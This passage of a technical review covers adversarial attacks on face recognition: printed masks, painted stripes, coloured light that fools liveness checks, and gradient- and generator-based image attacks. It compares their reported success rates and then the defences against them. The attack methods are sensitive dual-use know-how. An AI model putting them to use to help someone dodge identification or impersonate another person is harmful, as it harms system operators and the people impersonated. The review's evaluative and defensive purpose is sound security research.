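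The system identified a person once it had recognised them in seven out of ten consecutive frames. It failed to identify 29 of the 30 participants when they wore the computed pattern on fabric, but no more than five when they wore any of the comparison coverings. With only 30 participants, the true share of people the system would identify despite the pattern could be as high as about 17%. The test used one corridor and one camera. Zolfi and colleagues also ran the recorded faces through other networks, and the pattern had a similar effect.

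Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023) used face coverings for impersonation in *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization*. They trained a separate generator for each target, without a discriminator. Each generator redraws a decorative pattern in the style of another picture while moving the wearer's embedding towards the target's. The training also selects the style that works best for that target.

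Five women and five men wore the printed paper masks in short videos, with ten frames taken from each video at different angles. The attacker again had full knowledge of the network. With the new masks, 85.25% of the frames matched the target, compared with 76.75% for masks made with the method of Zolfi and colleagues. The match rate was 7.25% for fashionable masks, 3% for surgical masks and 1% for bare faces.

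The 400 frames for each method came from only 40 combinations of wearer and target, and frames from one video resemble one another. The test is therefore good evidence that both computed patterns work on a known network, but weaker evidence that one works better than the other. In digital tests for one target, the average success rate on unfamiliar network designs ranged from 43.4% to 87.5%, depending on the surrogate.

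### Painted stripes

Printed accessories need accurate colours and a good fit. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern simple enough to paint on the face by hand. Their program adjusts only the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons, using gradient steps to lower the similarity between photographs of the same person. The finished pattern is meant to work for everyone.

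To predict the results on real faces, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to add the patterns to 92 photographs of 32 people. The most effective pattern lowered the average accuracy of ten networks to 26.2%. They then painted patterns on 20 volunteers with water-based paint and paint sticks, taking five to ten minutes per pattern. They took 1,120 photographs of the volunteers with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances.

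| | Average of ten networks | Most affected network (FaceNet) | Least affected network (IResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paint | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% | 90.8% | 99.0% |
| Best computed pattern | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |

On real faces, the best pattern caused errors in about a fifth of comparisons, far fewer than the simulation predicted. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, each person's were all taken on the same day, and the researchers set each network's threshold using the unpainted photographs. Conditions at a street camera would usually be harder for the recognition system. But the simulation also used pictures of different people, so the test can't separate the effect of real paint from that of easier photographs.

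The computed pattern did clearly better than the random one, so the optimisation had some effect. Several participants reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore a computed pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a stricter threshold, which makes dodging easier. They don't say how many people tried this, or whether random patterns had the same effect.

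### Coloured light and the check for a live face

Attackers can also change a face's appearance with light. Vakhshiteh and colleagues describe a cap with small infrared lamps under the peak, and a projector that casts a computed pattern onto the face. Hwang and colleagues report that one visible-light attack let nine people evade FaceNet in 85.7% of attempts but impersonate someone else in only 32.4%.

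*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvColor, an attack in which the attacker presents a printed photograph of the target under a coloured lamp. Many systems first check whether the camera is seeing a live person, then check the image quality, and only then compare faces. The photograph already shows the right face, so the light only has to make the liveness check accept it.

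A colour is defined by three numbers, for red, green and blue. The program searches for them with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of guesses moves towards the best ones found so far. It needs only the liveness check's decision and the quality score. During the search, it simulates glare, blur and changes in brightness and angle. In digital tests, this raised the average number of queries from 76 to 24,315 but made the colours much more likely to keep working when conditions changed.

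Cao and colleagues photographed the prints with an iPhone 13 on a tripod. Under normal light, 7% of the photographs passed the liveness check, an open model called CDCN++. Under coloured light in the best arrangement, with the phone 60 centimetres from the print, 96% passed the check and 88% got through the whole system. The lamp and tripod together cost less than $38.

In a separate test with 100 photographs per arrangement, the most effective reusable colour got 87% of the photographs through the system when the lamp was at 30 degrees to the print, but only 42% when the camera was at 30 degrees instead.

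More elaborate attacks did worse against the same system in digital tests. Cao and colleagues adapted four query attacks from image classification and allowed them to make changes as large as AdvColor's. The best got 47% of images through all three stages, compared with 97% for a coloured filter. The attacks' patterns often passed the liveness check but damaged the face so badly that the quality check or the matcher rejected it. The comparison favours AdvColor, because the other attacks were designed to make small changes and had no term to protect image quality. It still shows that a simple change can succeed where a complex pattern fails, if it leaves the face intact for the later stages.

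Commercial liveness checks were much harder to fool. Cao and colleagues tried 500 photographs on two companies' systems, and only 10.6% passed one and 3.2% the other. They chose the colours at random, so a search tuned to either system might have done better. One system required the area around the face to be visible, which exposed the edges of the paper. The other often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before checking for a live face.

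AdvColor is a presentation attack suited to an unattended device, since a guard would notice someone holding up a photograph under a coloured lamp. Someone wearing patterned glasses or a face covering is a live person, which may help them pass a liveness check, but none of the experiments with worn patterns described here reports including such a check. Cao and colleagues did not test worn patterns. AdvColor's 88% therefore can't be ranked against the 81.77% for cardboard glasses or the 85.25% for paper face coverings.

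## Does a more complex attack work better?

Deb and colleagues directly compared AdvFaces with four other attacks by running them all on the same LFW photographs against the same systems, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. FGSM takes one gradient step and PGD takes many. GFLM moves facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and warps the rest of the face to fit. A3GN and AdvFaces use trained generators.

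| Attack | FaceNet | SphereFace | ArcFace | Commercial A | Commercial B | SSIM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging: FGSM | 99.96% | 98.71% | 35.30% | 32.48% | 18.75% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Dodging: PGD | 99.70% | 99.34% | 33.25% | 18.74% | 1.49% | 0.29 | 11.74 |
| Dodging: GFLM | 23.34% | 29.49% | 3.43% | 8.89% | 5.05% | 0.82 | 3.22 |
| Dodging: AdvFaces | 99.67% | 97.22% | 64.53% | 82.98% | 60.71% | 0.95 | 0.01 |
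| Impersonation: FGSM | 13.04% | 2.34% | 8.34% | 1.40% | 4.67% | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Impersonation: PGD | 76.79% | 9.03% | 19.50% | 1.76% | 12.49% | 0.77 | 11.74 |
| Impersonation: A3GN | 5.99% | 7.94% | 17.14% | 15.01% | 10.23% | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Impersonation: AdvFaces | 20.85% | 20.19% | 24.30% | 20.75% | 19.85% | 0.92 | 0.01 |

FGSM and PGD both followed FaceNet's gradients, and FGSM dodged FaceNet almost every time with a single step, so a more complex attack could barely improve on that. On ArcFace, AdvFaces dodged nearly twice as often as either FGSM or PGD, and its lead was larger on the commercial matchers. PGD took about 390 times as long as FGSM but dodged ArcFace and both commercial matchers less often.

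The extra steps did help with impersonation, where PGD beat FGSM on all five systems. PGD also beat AdvFaces by a wide margin on FaceNet, but lost to it on the other four. The AdvFaces rates barely varied between systems, so poor transfer explains little of its weakness at impersonation. Its masks failed about four times in five even on FaceNet, the network that guided its training. One likely reason is that a single generator has to produce a mask for any pair of people in one pass, while PGD works on each pair separately.

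### Was the test fair?

The low SSIM values for FGSM and PGD come partly from the settings. Deb and colleagues raised FGSM's step from 0.01 to 0.08 "to create more effective attacks". That is about 10 or 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, depending on whether their program scaled pixel values from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a single step of 1.75 levels was enough to dodge FaceNet on half the pairs. With a smaller step, FGSM's images could therefore have looked much closer to the originals and still dodged FaceNet often.

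The SSIM values are also hard to explain. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount whether the goal is dodging or impersonation, so the SSIM values for the two goals should be close, but they are 0.25 and 0.48.

Making large changes to images should have helped FGSM and PGD dodge unfamiliar systems. Both dodged SphereFace slightly more often than AdvFaces did, but AdvFaces dodged ArcFace and both commercial matchers more often. The settings therefore exaggerate AdvFaces' advantage in appearance, but they don't explain its lead in dodging those three systems. Commercial matcher B recognised people in 98.5% of comparisons with PGD's images, even though the images were visibly damaged, with an SSIM of 0.29.

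Other choices put the older attacks at a disadvantage:

- The PGD program could only impersonate, so for dodging the researchers had it imitate a random stranger instead of moving directly away from the person's own embedding. This may be why it did worse than FGSM.
- GFLM used a fixed-list classifier instead of FaceNet, so its FaceNet result measures transfer, while the other attacks had full access to that network.
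- The A3GN in the table is Deb and colleagues' own version, which impersonated targets on FaceNet only 5.99% of the time after training on it. The original reached 98.92% on ArcFace, so the table is weak evidence about it.

GFLM's SSIM may also be misleadingly low. SSIM compares the same positions in both pictures, so slightly moving an eye lowers the score even if the face looks normal.

None of the gradient attacks used the usual techniques for making an attack transfer to other models, such as momentum or several surrogate models. In the later *AdvFaceGAN* tests, a gradient attack with momentum succeeded at impersonation more often than AdvFaces on all three commercial services, with nearly the same structural similarity (SSIM) to the original images.

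The time per image also excludes training. AdvFaces took about half a day to train on the laptop used for *AdvFaceGAN*. At the speeds in the table, it would have to process roughly 3,700 photographs before it saved time over PGD, and about two million over FGSM. These figures are rough because the timings come from different machines.

### When a simpler pattern transfers better

*Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) gives another case in which a single gradient step (FGSM) beat more elaborate methods. Against an unfamiliar network, FGSM succeeded 31.3% of the time. Adding more steps and momentum lowered the rate to 17.4%, and adding random resizing as well raised it only to 22.8%. A method meant to keep the pattern effective when the image shifts slightly succeeded 7.6% of the time.

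The order changed when the researchers restricted the pattern to low and middle frequencies, which form broad and medium-sized areas of light and dark instead of fine speckles. FGSM rose to 61.0%, momentum to 79.3%, and momentum with random resizing to 81.9%. These differences were much larger than the variation across five runs of each test. The extra steps helped only when the attack couldn't use fine detail, which probably worked better against the surrogate than against the target.

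Tong and colleagues found something similar with patterns for face coverings. Their FACESEC tests varied the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge and goal, and the number of people sharing a pattern. They compared PGD with eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and face coverings, all drawn onto photographs digitally. The table gives dodging rates, and the first three columns of results are averages over five classifiers with a fixed list of 100 people.

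| Change | Full knowledge | No knowledge | Full knowledge, pattern shared by 20 people | Open VGGFace, no knowledge | Open FaceNet, no knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the whole image | 98% | 76% | 10% | 26% | 55% |
| Eyeglass frames | 99% | 11% | 20% | 79% | 54% |
| Stickers | 97% | 2% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| Face covering | 100% | 28% | 71% | 67% | 62% |

Nearly every attack worked when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. The attacks differed more when the attacker knew less or had to use one pattern for many people. Face coverings were by far the best shared pattern. Against unfamiliar fixed-list classifiers, they were also the best of the three wearable changes, but PGD did much better than all three. Against the open VGGFace system, glasses did better than face coverings.

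The face covering had the coarsest pattern, a grid of 16 by 8 coloured squares. Tong and colleagues chose a coarse grid because cloth can't reproduce fine detail, but the coarseness may also have helped the attack transfer, as may the covering's larger area. Some of its success may come from hiding the mouth and nose, since ordinary coverings also lowered recognition in the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues.

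### Noise, makeup and generated faces

*SIDeR* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with 18 others on four networks, at a false accept rate of 1%. The other methods' results are identical to those in *Adv-CPG* (2025), which measured how often an altered photograph matched a chosen target person. As in the Adv-TGD tests, three of the networks served as surrogates and the fourth was the one attacked.

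The table lists a selection of attacks. MI-FGSM is FGSM with many steps and momentum, and TI-DIM adds random resizing and tolerance to shifts. AMT-GAN transfers makeup from another photograph, and Adv-CPG uses a diffusion model to create a new portrait in a new setting.

| Attack | Kind | Average success | Success on FaceNet | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered photograph | 5.4% | 1.3% | – |
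| FGSM | Noise | 28.3% | 2.8% | – |
| PGD | Noise | 46.4% | 19.1% | 0.86 |
| MI-FGSM | Noise | 51.1% | 23.9% | – |
| TI-DIM | Noise | 42.7% | 14.2% | – |
| TIP-IM | Noise | 51.6% | 49.4% | 0.92 |
| Adv-Makeup | Makeup from a GAN | 14.2% | 1.2% | 0.99 |
| AMT-GAN | Makeup from a GAN | 29.6% | 7.3% | 0.79 |
| DiffAM | Makeup from a diffusion model | 76.8% | 64.0% | 0.89 |
| Adv-CPG | New portrait from a diffusion model | 79.7% | 63.7% | 0.90 |

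The diffusion attacks were clearly the most successful here, but using a generator didn't guarantee a good result. AMT-GAN barely beat a single gradient step on average. Adv-Makeup did worse than that step, and on FaceNet it did no better than an unaltered photograph. Adv-Makeup's SSIM is high because it changes so little of the picture. Adv-CPG's SSIM is hard to interpret because it places the person in a new setting, so the background can't closely match the original photograph's.

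SIDeR reports a success rate of about 97%, but this figure can't go in the same table as the rates for earlier attacks. SIDeR makes a face that looks like somebody else to people while the network still recognises the original person. Bao and colleagues count that match as a success, which is the opposite of dodging and doesn't involve a target. By their definition, an unaltered photograph would succeed every time, yet their table gives unaltered photographs a rate of 5.38%, which makes sense only as the rate of accidental matches with a chosen target. The claim that SIDeR beats the earlier attacks therefore rests on a comparison of two different tasks.

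### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Published success rates for PGD against FaceNet range from under 20% to almost 100%. With full access to the network, Deb and colleagues measured 99.70% for dodging and 76.79% for impersonation. Without that access, Tong and colleagues measured 55% for dodging, and *Adv-CPG* reports 19% for impersonation. Comparing one of these figures with another paper's result for a new attack could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

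An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the photographs used, and even more on the target network. In the *Adv-CPG* comparison, TIP-IM succeeded against FaceNet 59.8% of the time on one collection of portraits and 39.1% on the other, with the same threshold. On the second collection, FGSM succeeded 53.0% of the time against MobileFace and 1.4% against FaceNet.

Papers also define success differently. Ahmadieh and Karimian count the generated images that a system accepts as the target, even if it also accepts them as the original person. In an invented example, an attacker alters five photographs of Anna to impersonate Bella. The network's threshold is 0.17 at a false accept rate of 1% and 0.28 at 0.1%.

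| Altered photograph | Score against Bella | Score against Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

At the looser threshold, four of the five photographs match Bella, so the impersonation rate is 80%. At the stricter threshold, it is 40%. If success means that Bella ranks above Anna in a search, only the fourth photograph succeeds, and the rate is 20%. The dodging rate is 0% at the looser threshold, because all five photographs still match Anna, and 40% at the stricter one. Under SIDeR's definition, the looser threshold gives 100%.

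A different definition of success can reverse the order of two attacks. In verification, *Adv-CPG* reports a higher average success rate for MI-FGSM than for TI-DIM (51.1% against 42.7%). In searches through a gallery of 500 people from LFW, where the target had to rank first, MI-FGSM succeeded 5.8% of the time and TI-DIM 12.9%. The paper's own attack fell from 79.7% to 34.6%. The two tests also used different photographs, so the definition may not explain the whole change.

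### The attacks side by side

Kilany and Mahfouz sort eight attacks by the knowledge they require, how they measure the change, and their goal, but not by the effort they take. They also list FGSM and PGD as universal, although both normally compute a new pattern for each photograph. The table below adds effort and visibility, and describes transfer in words rather than numbers because the transfer rates come from different tests. It omits AdvColor, which starts from a photograph of the target.

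| Attack | Pixels changed | What the attacker needs | Work beforehand | Work per image or use | Transfer | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel search | One | Probabilities or scores from the target | None | Thousands of queries | Untested on open face systems | At most an odd dot |
| FGSM | All | A network's gradient | None | 0.03 s | Weak for impersonation, mixed for dodging | Nothing or heavy noise, depending on the limit |
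| PGD | All | A network's gradient | None | About 12 s | Often weak without aids such as momentum | Nothing or heavy noise, depending on the limit |
| Evolutionary search | Potentially all | The target's decisions | None | Thousands of queries | Not needed | Faint noise after enough queries |
| GFLM | Most, through warping | A fixed-list classifier | Training the classifier | About 3 s | Weak | A slightly warped face |
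| AdvFaces | Mainly around the eyes and nose | One surrogate, during training | About half a day | 0.01 s | Good for dodging, weak for impersonation | Faint changes |
| AdvFaceGAN | Potentially the whole crop | Eight surrogates, during training | Five and a half days | 0.25 s | Good for impersonation | Faint noise |
| Adv-TGD | Most of the face | Three surrogates and a diffusion model | None, if the models are available | 88 s | Good at a loose threshold, weaker on FaceNet | A natural face, perhaps of someone else |
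| Patterned face covering | Lower face | A network's gradient | Computing and printing the pattern | Putting it on | Good in one corridor test | An obvious patterned covering |
| Painted stripes | Parts of the face | A network's gradient | Computing the pattern | 5–10 minutes | Weak on most networks | Obvious face paint |

Computing time rarely stops an attacker, because most of these attacks need little of it. Getting enough queries, a suitable surrogate or a chance to submit an altered file is often harder. Worn patterns don't require submitting an altered file, but they are visible. Paint also takes time to apply, although the painters working with Borsukiewicz and colleagues became faster with practice.

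### What a sounder measure needs

A success rate measured at one size of change doesn't show how an attack performs at others. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends plotting the success rate against the limit on the change. The median change needed to dodge FaceNet was 1.75 levels with FGSM, which takes one gradient step, and 1.17 with a many-step attack. At a limit of 1.5, the many-step attack would therefore succeed on more than half the pairs and FGSM on fewer than half. At a much larger limit both succeed almost every time, which is probably why FGSM and PGD look equally good on FaceNet in the AdvFaces table.

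Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, approach the problem from the system's side. They define robustness as the probability that no allowed change produces a wrong decision:

robustness = P(no x′ exists with d(x, x′) < ε and h(x′) ≠ y)

Here x is a pair of photographs, x′ the altered pair, d the size of the change, ε its limit, h the system's decision and y the correct answer. An attack can miss a change that would cause an error, so the share of pairs the system still gets right under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness.

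A thorough search is slow and must be repeated for each system. Zhang and Sun's tool, RobFace, instead tests every system on the same prepared photographs. To build the set for glasses, they used one network's gradients to make about 600,000 altered pairs, ranging from nearly harmless to very effective. An optimisation program then chose the 2,334 that best reproduced the robustness PGD had measured on five systems. They built similar sets for face coverings, lighting, lens distortion, age, pose, and changes limited by L2 or L∞ size.

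Across nine systems, including the five used for tuning, RobFace scores correlated with PGD's results at 0.90 to 0.99, depending on the kind of change. A RobFace test took 40 seconds on average, compared with 96 minutes for PGD. Zhang and Sun put the speed-up at about 200 times, although these averages give about 140.

The choice of test photographs mattered a lot. When Zhang and Sun used randomly altered photographs for the glasses test, the correlation with PGD fell from 0.90 to 0.19. When they selected photographs only for agreement with PGD on the five tuning systems, the correlation was perfect on those five but −0.83 on the others, so the test tended to rank those in reverse order. The full method avoids this by also favouring photographs that fool many systems and separate strong systems from weak ones.

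A single overall score would also hide differences in a system's robustness. AttentionNet, for example, was among the most robust networks to changes in pose but among the least robust to glasses. A high correlation between RobFace and PGD shows only that they rank the systems similarly. In the lighting test, they agreed on the order but gave noticeably different levels of robustness. It is also uncertain how well RobFace would work on very different designs, because only a few systems were left over after tuning.

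Another weakness of a published test set is that developers can train on it. Zhang and Sun tried this with AttentionNet, and its score on the glasses test rose from 0 to 0.98. When they sampled a new set of photographs with a different random seed, the score dropped to 0.52. They attribute the remaining gain to a real improvement from training on altered faces.

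## Which defences stop which attacks?

Every defence relies on some property of the attack and fails against attacks that lack it. For example, a defence may rely on an altered pixel looking out of place, or on the attacker having to upload a file.

| Defence | What it relies on | Best suited to | Weak against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | Altered pixels differ from their neighbours | A few scattered pixels | Smooth patterns, printed accessories |
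| Adversarial training | The change stays within the limit used in training | Small changes of the same kind | Larger or more concentrated changes |
| Detector | The attack leaves familiar traces | Noise and additive masks | Unfamiliar attacks |
| Purification | The change can be subtracted | Additive masks | Warped or redrawn faces |
| Controlled image entry | The attacker has to submit an altered file | All purely digital attacks | Worn patterns |
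| Live-face check | No live person is in front of the camera | Printed photographs, replayed videos | Patterns on a real face |
| Query limit | The attack needs many answers | One-pixel and evolutionary searches | Attacks prepared on a surrogate |
| Human review | People still see the attacker's own face | Impersonation, visible accessories | Dodging that raises no alert, redrawn faces |

Researchers have tested most of the image-processing defences only against attackers who didn't know about them. These results are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against attackers who adapt to them.

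### Filtering and pixel repair

A median filter slides a small window over the image. It sorts the values in the window and gives the central pixel the middle one. In this invented greyscale patch, an attacker has changed the central pixel from 121 to 255:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | 120 | 121 |
| 119 | 255 | 122 |
| 120 | 121 | 123 |

In order, the values are 118, 119, 120, 120, 121, 121, 122, 123 and 255. The median is the fifth value, 121, so the filter restores the original value, whereas averaging would give about 135. Even an attacker who knows about the filter wouldn't gain by choosing another colour, because the median of this window stays between 120 and 121 whatever the central value is. At a sharp edge such as an eyelid, the two middle values among the neighbouring pixels can be further apart, so the attacker may be able to change the result more.

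If the attack instead brightens the whole nine-pixel patch by 8, as part of a smooth pattern across the cheek, the median also rises by 8, so the median filter preserves the pattern. The filter also fails when the attacker controls at least five of the nine pixels, as happens almost everywhere on a printed face covering.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) found median filtering particularly effective against attacks with a small L0 size. Another defence reduces colour depth by rounding every value to one of a few levels. With eight levels, about 36 apart, rounding usually removes a change of 8 but not one of 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that reducing colour depth worked well against L2 and L∞ attacks and less well against L0 attacks, when the attacker was unaware of the defence.

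*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested an attacker who knew about the median filter and treated it as part of the classifier. On handwritten digits, the attack needed no more distortion on average than without the filter, and some filters made the attack easier. The attacker could change many pixels, so this result doesn't contradict the argument about single-pixel changes.

Pixel repair changes only the parts of an image that look altered. Morshed and colleagues list one method that denoises selected patches and stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, and another that restored accuracy to 98.7%. They caution that defences tuned to such small images may struggle with larger ones, and that the first method can alter legitimate detail. On a face, it might alter the bright reflection in an eye, which also differs sharply from its surroundings.

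*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested filtering on faces. The organisers computed the attacks on an ArcFace surrogate, without taking the teams' defences into account. The winning team blurred each image before passing it to FaceNet, and the runner-up used a restoration network to remove noise. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

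| Attack | Blur, then FaceNet | Restoration, then IR-SE50 |
|---|---|---|
| SI-FGSM (gradients from several scaled copies), dodging | 14.0% | 20.8% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1% | 10.9% |
| PI-FGSM (noise in patches), dodging | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8% | 13.9% |
| Grid of black lines, dodging | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Changes to the pixels' most significant bits, dodging | 81.8% | 99.95% |

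Neither defence was effective against the last two attacks, which make large, visible changes without using gradients. Tremoço and colleagues attribute the low SI-FGSM rates to the blur, but they don't report results for the same FaceNet without it. Attacks computed on other networks tend to transfer poorly to FaceNet, so the choice of network may partly explain the low rates.

### Adversarial training

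Adversarial training hardens the network itself by training it on attacked images. In the version that Yang and colleagues adapted to faces, training looks for the network parameters that minimise

mean of max ℓ(x + η, y), with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is a training photograph, y the person in it, η the perturbation and ℓ the network's error. For each batch, the program runs PGD to find the perturbation that raises the error most, then adjusts the network to lower the error on the altered photographs. Yang and colleagues limited the perturbation to 8 levels and used nine PGD steps, so each update took about ten times the usual computation.

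They then attacked the defended systems with many gradient steps and full access to the network. The table gives the median change needed for dodging, on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column gives the L2 size as a root-mean-square change per value.

| Defence | LFW pairs classified correctly, no attack | L∞ limit needed | L2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 networks) | 98.2–99.7% | 1.06–1.78 | 0.58–0.91 |
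| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 1.36 |
| Reduced colour depth | 99.6% | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 2.05 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 91.3% | 10.34 | 2.37 |

Adversarial training gave by far the most protection against L∞ attacks, but the resulting network misjudged about one in eleven pairs of unaltered face images. Versions trained with the loss functions of SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, or a similar one, were even less accurate, judging only 85.0% to 88.9% of these pairs correctly. Few operators would accept that many errors on genuine users to protect against a rare attack.

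The protection was also much weaker against L2 attacks. PGD searched only for changes of up to 8 levels per value, so the network was not trained on larger changes concentrated in fewer places. A single pixel changed by 255 levels exceeds that limit, and so do printed glasses.

Random resizing protected almost as well against L2 attacks and barely reduced accuracy. An attacker could probably succeed with a smaller change than the table suggests by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image, as designers of worn patterns do.

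Other tests on faces found less benefit from adversarial training. *Face-Off* (2020) reports that it lowered ordinary accuracy in every case and raised accuracy under attack only from 41.49% to 48.59%. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) found that it made ArcFace worse even under attack. ArcFace accepted 11.23% of attacked genuine pairs, down from 34.27%, and 96.42% of unaltered genuine pairs, down from 99.82%.

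The FaceGuard test used six dodging attacks. One warps the face and another edits its attributes, and neither resembles the small changes used in adversarial training. The test also fixed the false accept rate at 0.1%. If adversarial training makes a network worse at telling people apart, the network needs a stricter threshold to hold that rate, and a stricter threshold makes dodging easier.

### Detectors and unfamiliar attacks

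A detector tries to flag altered images without changing the recognition network. Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, built one that uses the network's internal features. At each of the network's 16 blocks of layers, it measured how far the photograph's features were from the typical features of each of 500 people. The resulting 8,000 distances show how the photograph's features move towards or away from each person's between blocks. In an impersonation, they may start near the attacker's features and end near the target's, and a small second network learns to recognise such unusual patterns.

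Massoli and colleagues trained detectors on attacks against a fixed-list classifier and tested them on a type they had not been trained on, attacks that move embeddings. The researchers report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random altered image a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one; guessing gives 0.5. The best detector scored 0.98 on attacks meant to produce a match with a chosen person, but only 0.70 on attacks meant to produce a match with any wrong person. The researchers suggest that the second kind of attack stops at the nearest wrong match, so its path stays close to normal. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

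In the FaceGuard tests, the same design did badly on other kinds of attack. Its two versions, trained on three gradient attacks, classified 56% and 62% of images correctly when the attack was AdvFaces. Both scored 50% on warped faces and edited attributes, which is no better than guessing.

FaceGuard trains its detector against a generator that keeps producing new additive masks. The detector classified 99.81% of images correctly across six attacks. Deb and colleagues call all six unseen, but the generator is close to a copy of AdvFaces with random variation added, so the AdvFaces result is not an independent test. The result on warped faces is better evidence because warping involves no mask, and the detector missed only 44 of 9,164 warped faces.

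Later detectors often start from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, added a small trainable part to CLIP, trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on seven others. Most accuracies were above 98%. The lowest was 94.47%, for a detector trained on FGSM and tested on TIP-IM. That detector scored only 84.39% on macro-F1, which weights genuine and altered images equally. The gap suggests that altered images far outnumbered genuine ones in the test, although genuine images are far more common in ordinary use. All eight attacks used gradients, and none was designed to evade the detector.

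*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on general images. A detector trained only on PGD attacks also performed well against four other attacks, including one that shifts pixels instead of adding noise.

The 2025 competition was a harder test for detectors of altered face images, because three of its four test attacks were missing from the training set. The winning network missed 0.19% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.47% of genuine ones. Another team's detector wrongly flagged only 0.43% of genuine images but missed 8.73% of altered ones, and its AUC fell to 0.77 on the grid of black lines. Neither detector was tested against attackers who knew about it.

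Even a low false alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one photograph in 1,000 were an attack, the winning detector would catch nearly all 100 attacks among 100,000 photographs, but it would also flag about 3,470 genuine ones.

### Subtracting the mask

Purification tries to undo the attack. FaceGuard's purifier is a second network with the same design as its mask generator. It looks at the altered photograph, estimates the mask and subtracts the estimate:

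x_purified = x′ − P(x′)

If a mask raises a pixel from 153 to 166 and the purifier estimates a change of 10, it subtracts 10 and outputs 156. Training rewards the purifier when the repaired photograph matches the original person again and the detector classifies it as real. It penalises large corrections and any remaining difference from the original photograph.

FaceGuard's estimate of the adversarial mask is fairly rough. The cosine between the true and estimated masks averaged 0.52, and slight changes across the whole face were harder to estimate than local ones. But the estimate only has to be good enough to bring a genuine pair's similarity score back above the threshold. FaceGuard raised the share of attacked genuine pairs that ArcFace accepted from 34.27% to 77.46%. These figures are averages over all six attacks, so they don't show how much of the gain came from additive masks.

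A genuine photograph has no mask to remove, so any correction can only damage it. Kilany and Mahfouz therefore recommend purifying only images that a detector has flagged. FaceGuard works this way, and acceptance of unaltered genuine pairs fell only from 99.82% to 99.81%. Five other purifiers in the comparison lowered it to between 93.71% and 97.54%.

A diffusion model can also purify an image by adding random noise to drown out the perturbation, then removing the noise to rebuild a clean picture. *NADD* (2026) explains that too much noise destroys the picture's content and causes new errors. To limit this damage, *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds strong noise only where the classifier's attention is highest and weak noise elsewhere. This could be risky on faces, because the eyes and nose carry much of the information about identity, and rebuilding them from heavy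 noise might produce a convincing face of somebody else.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker with access to a detector can add its output to the attack's own loss. For dodging, the attacker would minimise

s(x′, r) + λ · D(x′)

where s is the similarity score, D is the detector's suspicion and λ sets how much avoiding detection matters. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and Massoli and colleagues acknowledge that many such schemes fail against strong attackers.

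Deb and colleagues did not test FaceGuard against an attacker who knew about it, but one of their side experiments suggests that such an attacker might defeat it. They trained a version of FaceGuard whose mask generator had to fool both the detector and the face matcher. The resulting detector classified AdvFaces images with 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

Purifiers can be attacked in a similar way. If the purifier is an ordinary network, the attacker can calculate gradients through it. If it isn't, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a way to evaluate purification defences. The method relies on the purified image staying close to the input. The attacker runs the real purifier, then calculates the gradient as though the purifier had left the image unchanged.

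### Measures outside the model

*Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes digital attacks as edits to an existing image. An operator can block many of them by controlling where images come from. If staff take every enrolment photograph, an employee cannot submit one that also matches an accomplice. A system that accepts images only from its own camera blocks both additive masks and redrawn faces, provided nobody can inject a file between the camera and the recognition software. These controls don't help anyone who collects photographs from the web, where people may have altered them for privacy.

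Live-face checks target printed photographs and replayed videos, not worn patterns. Some newer detectors cover both physical and digital attacks. *UniShield* (2026), for example, sorts attacks into six types: prints, replays, adversarial images and three kinds of digital face manipulation. Unfamiliar attacks are a problem for these detectors too. The combined matcher and detector in *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) reached only 72.36% accuracy on unfamiliar deepfakes.

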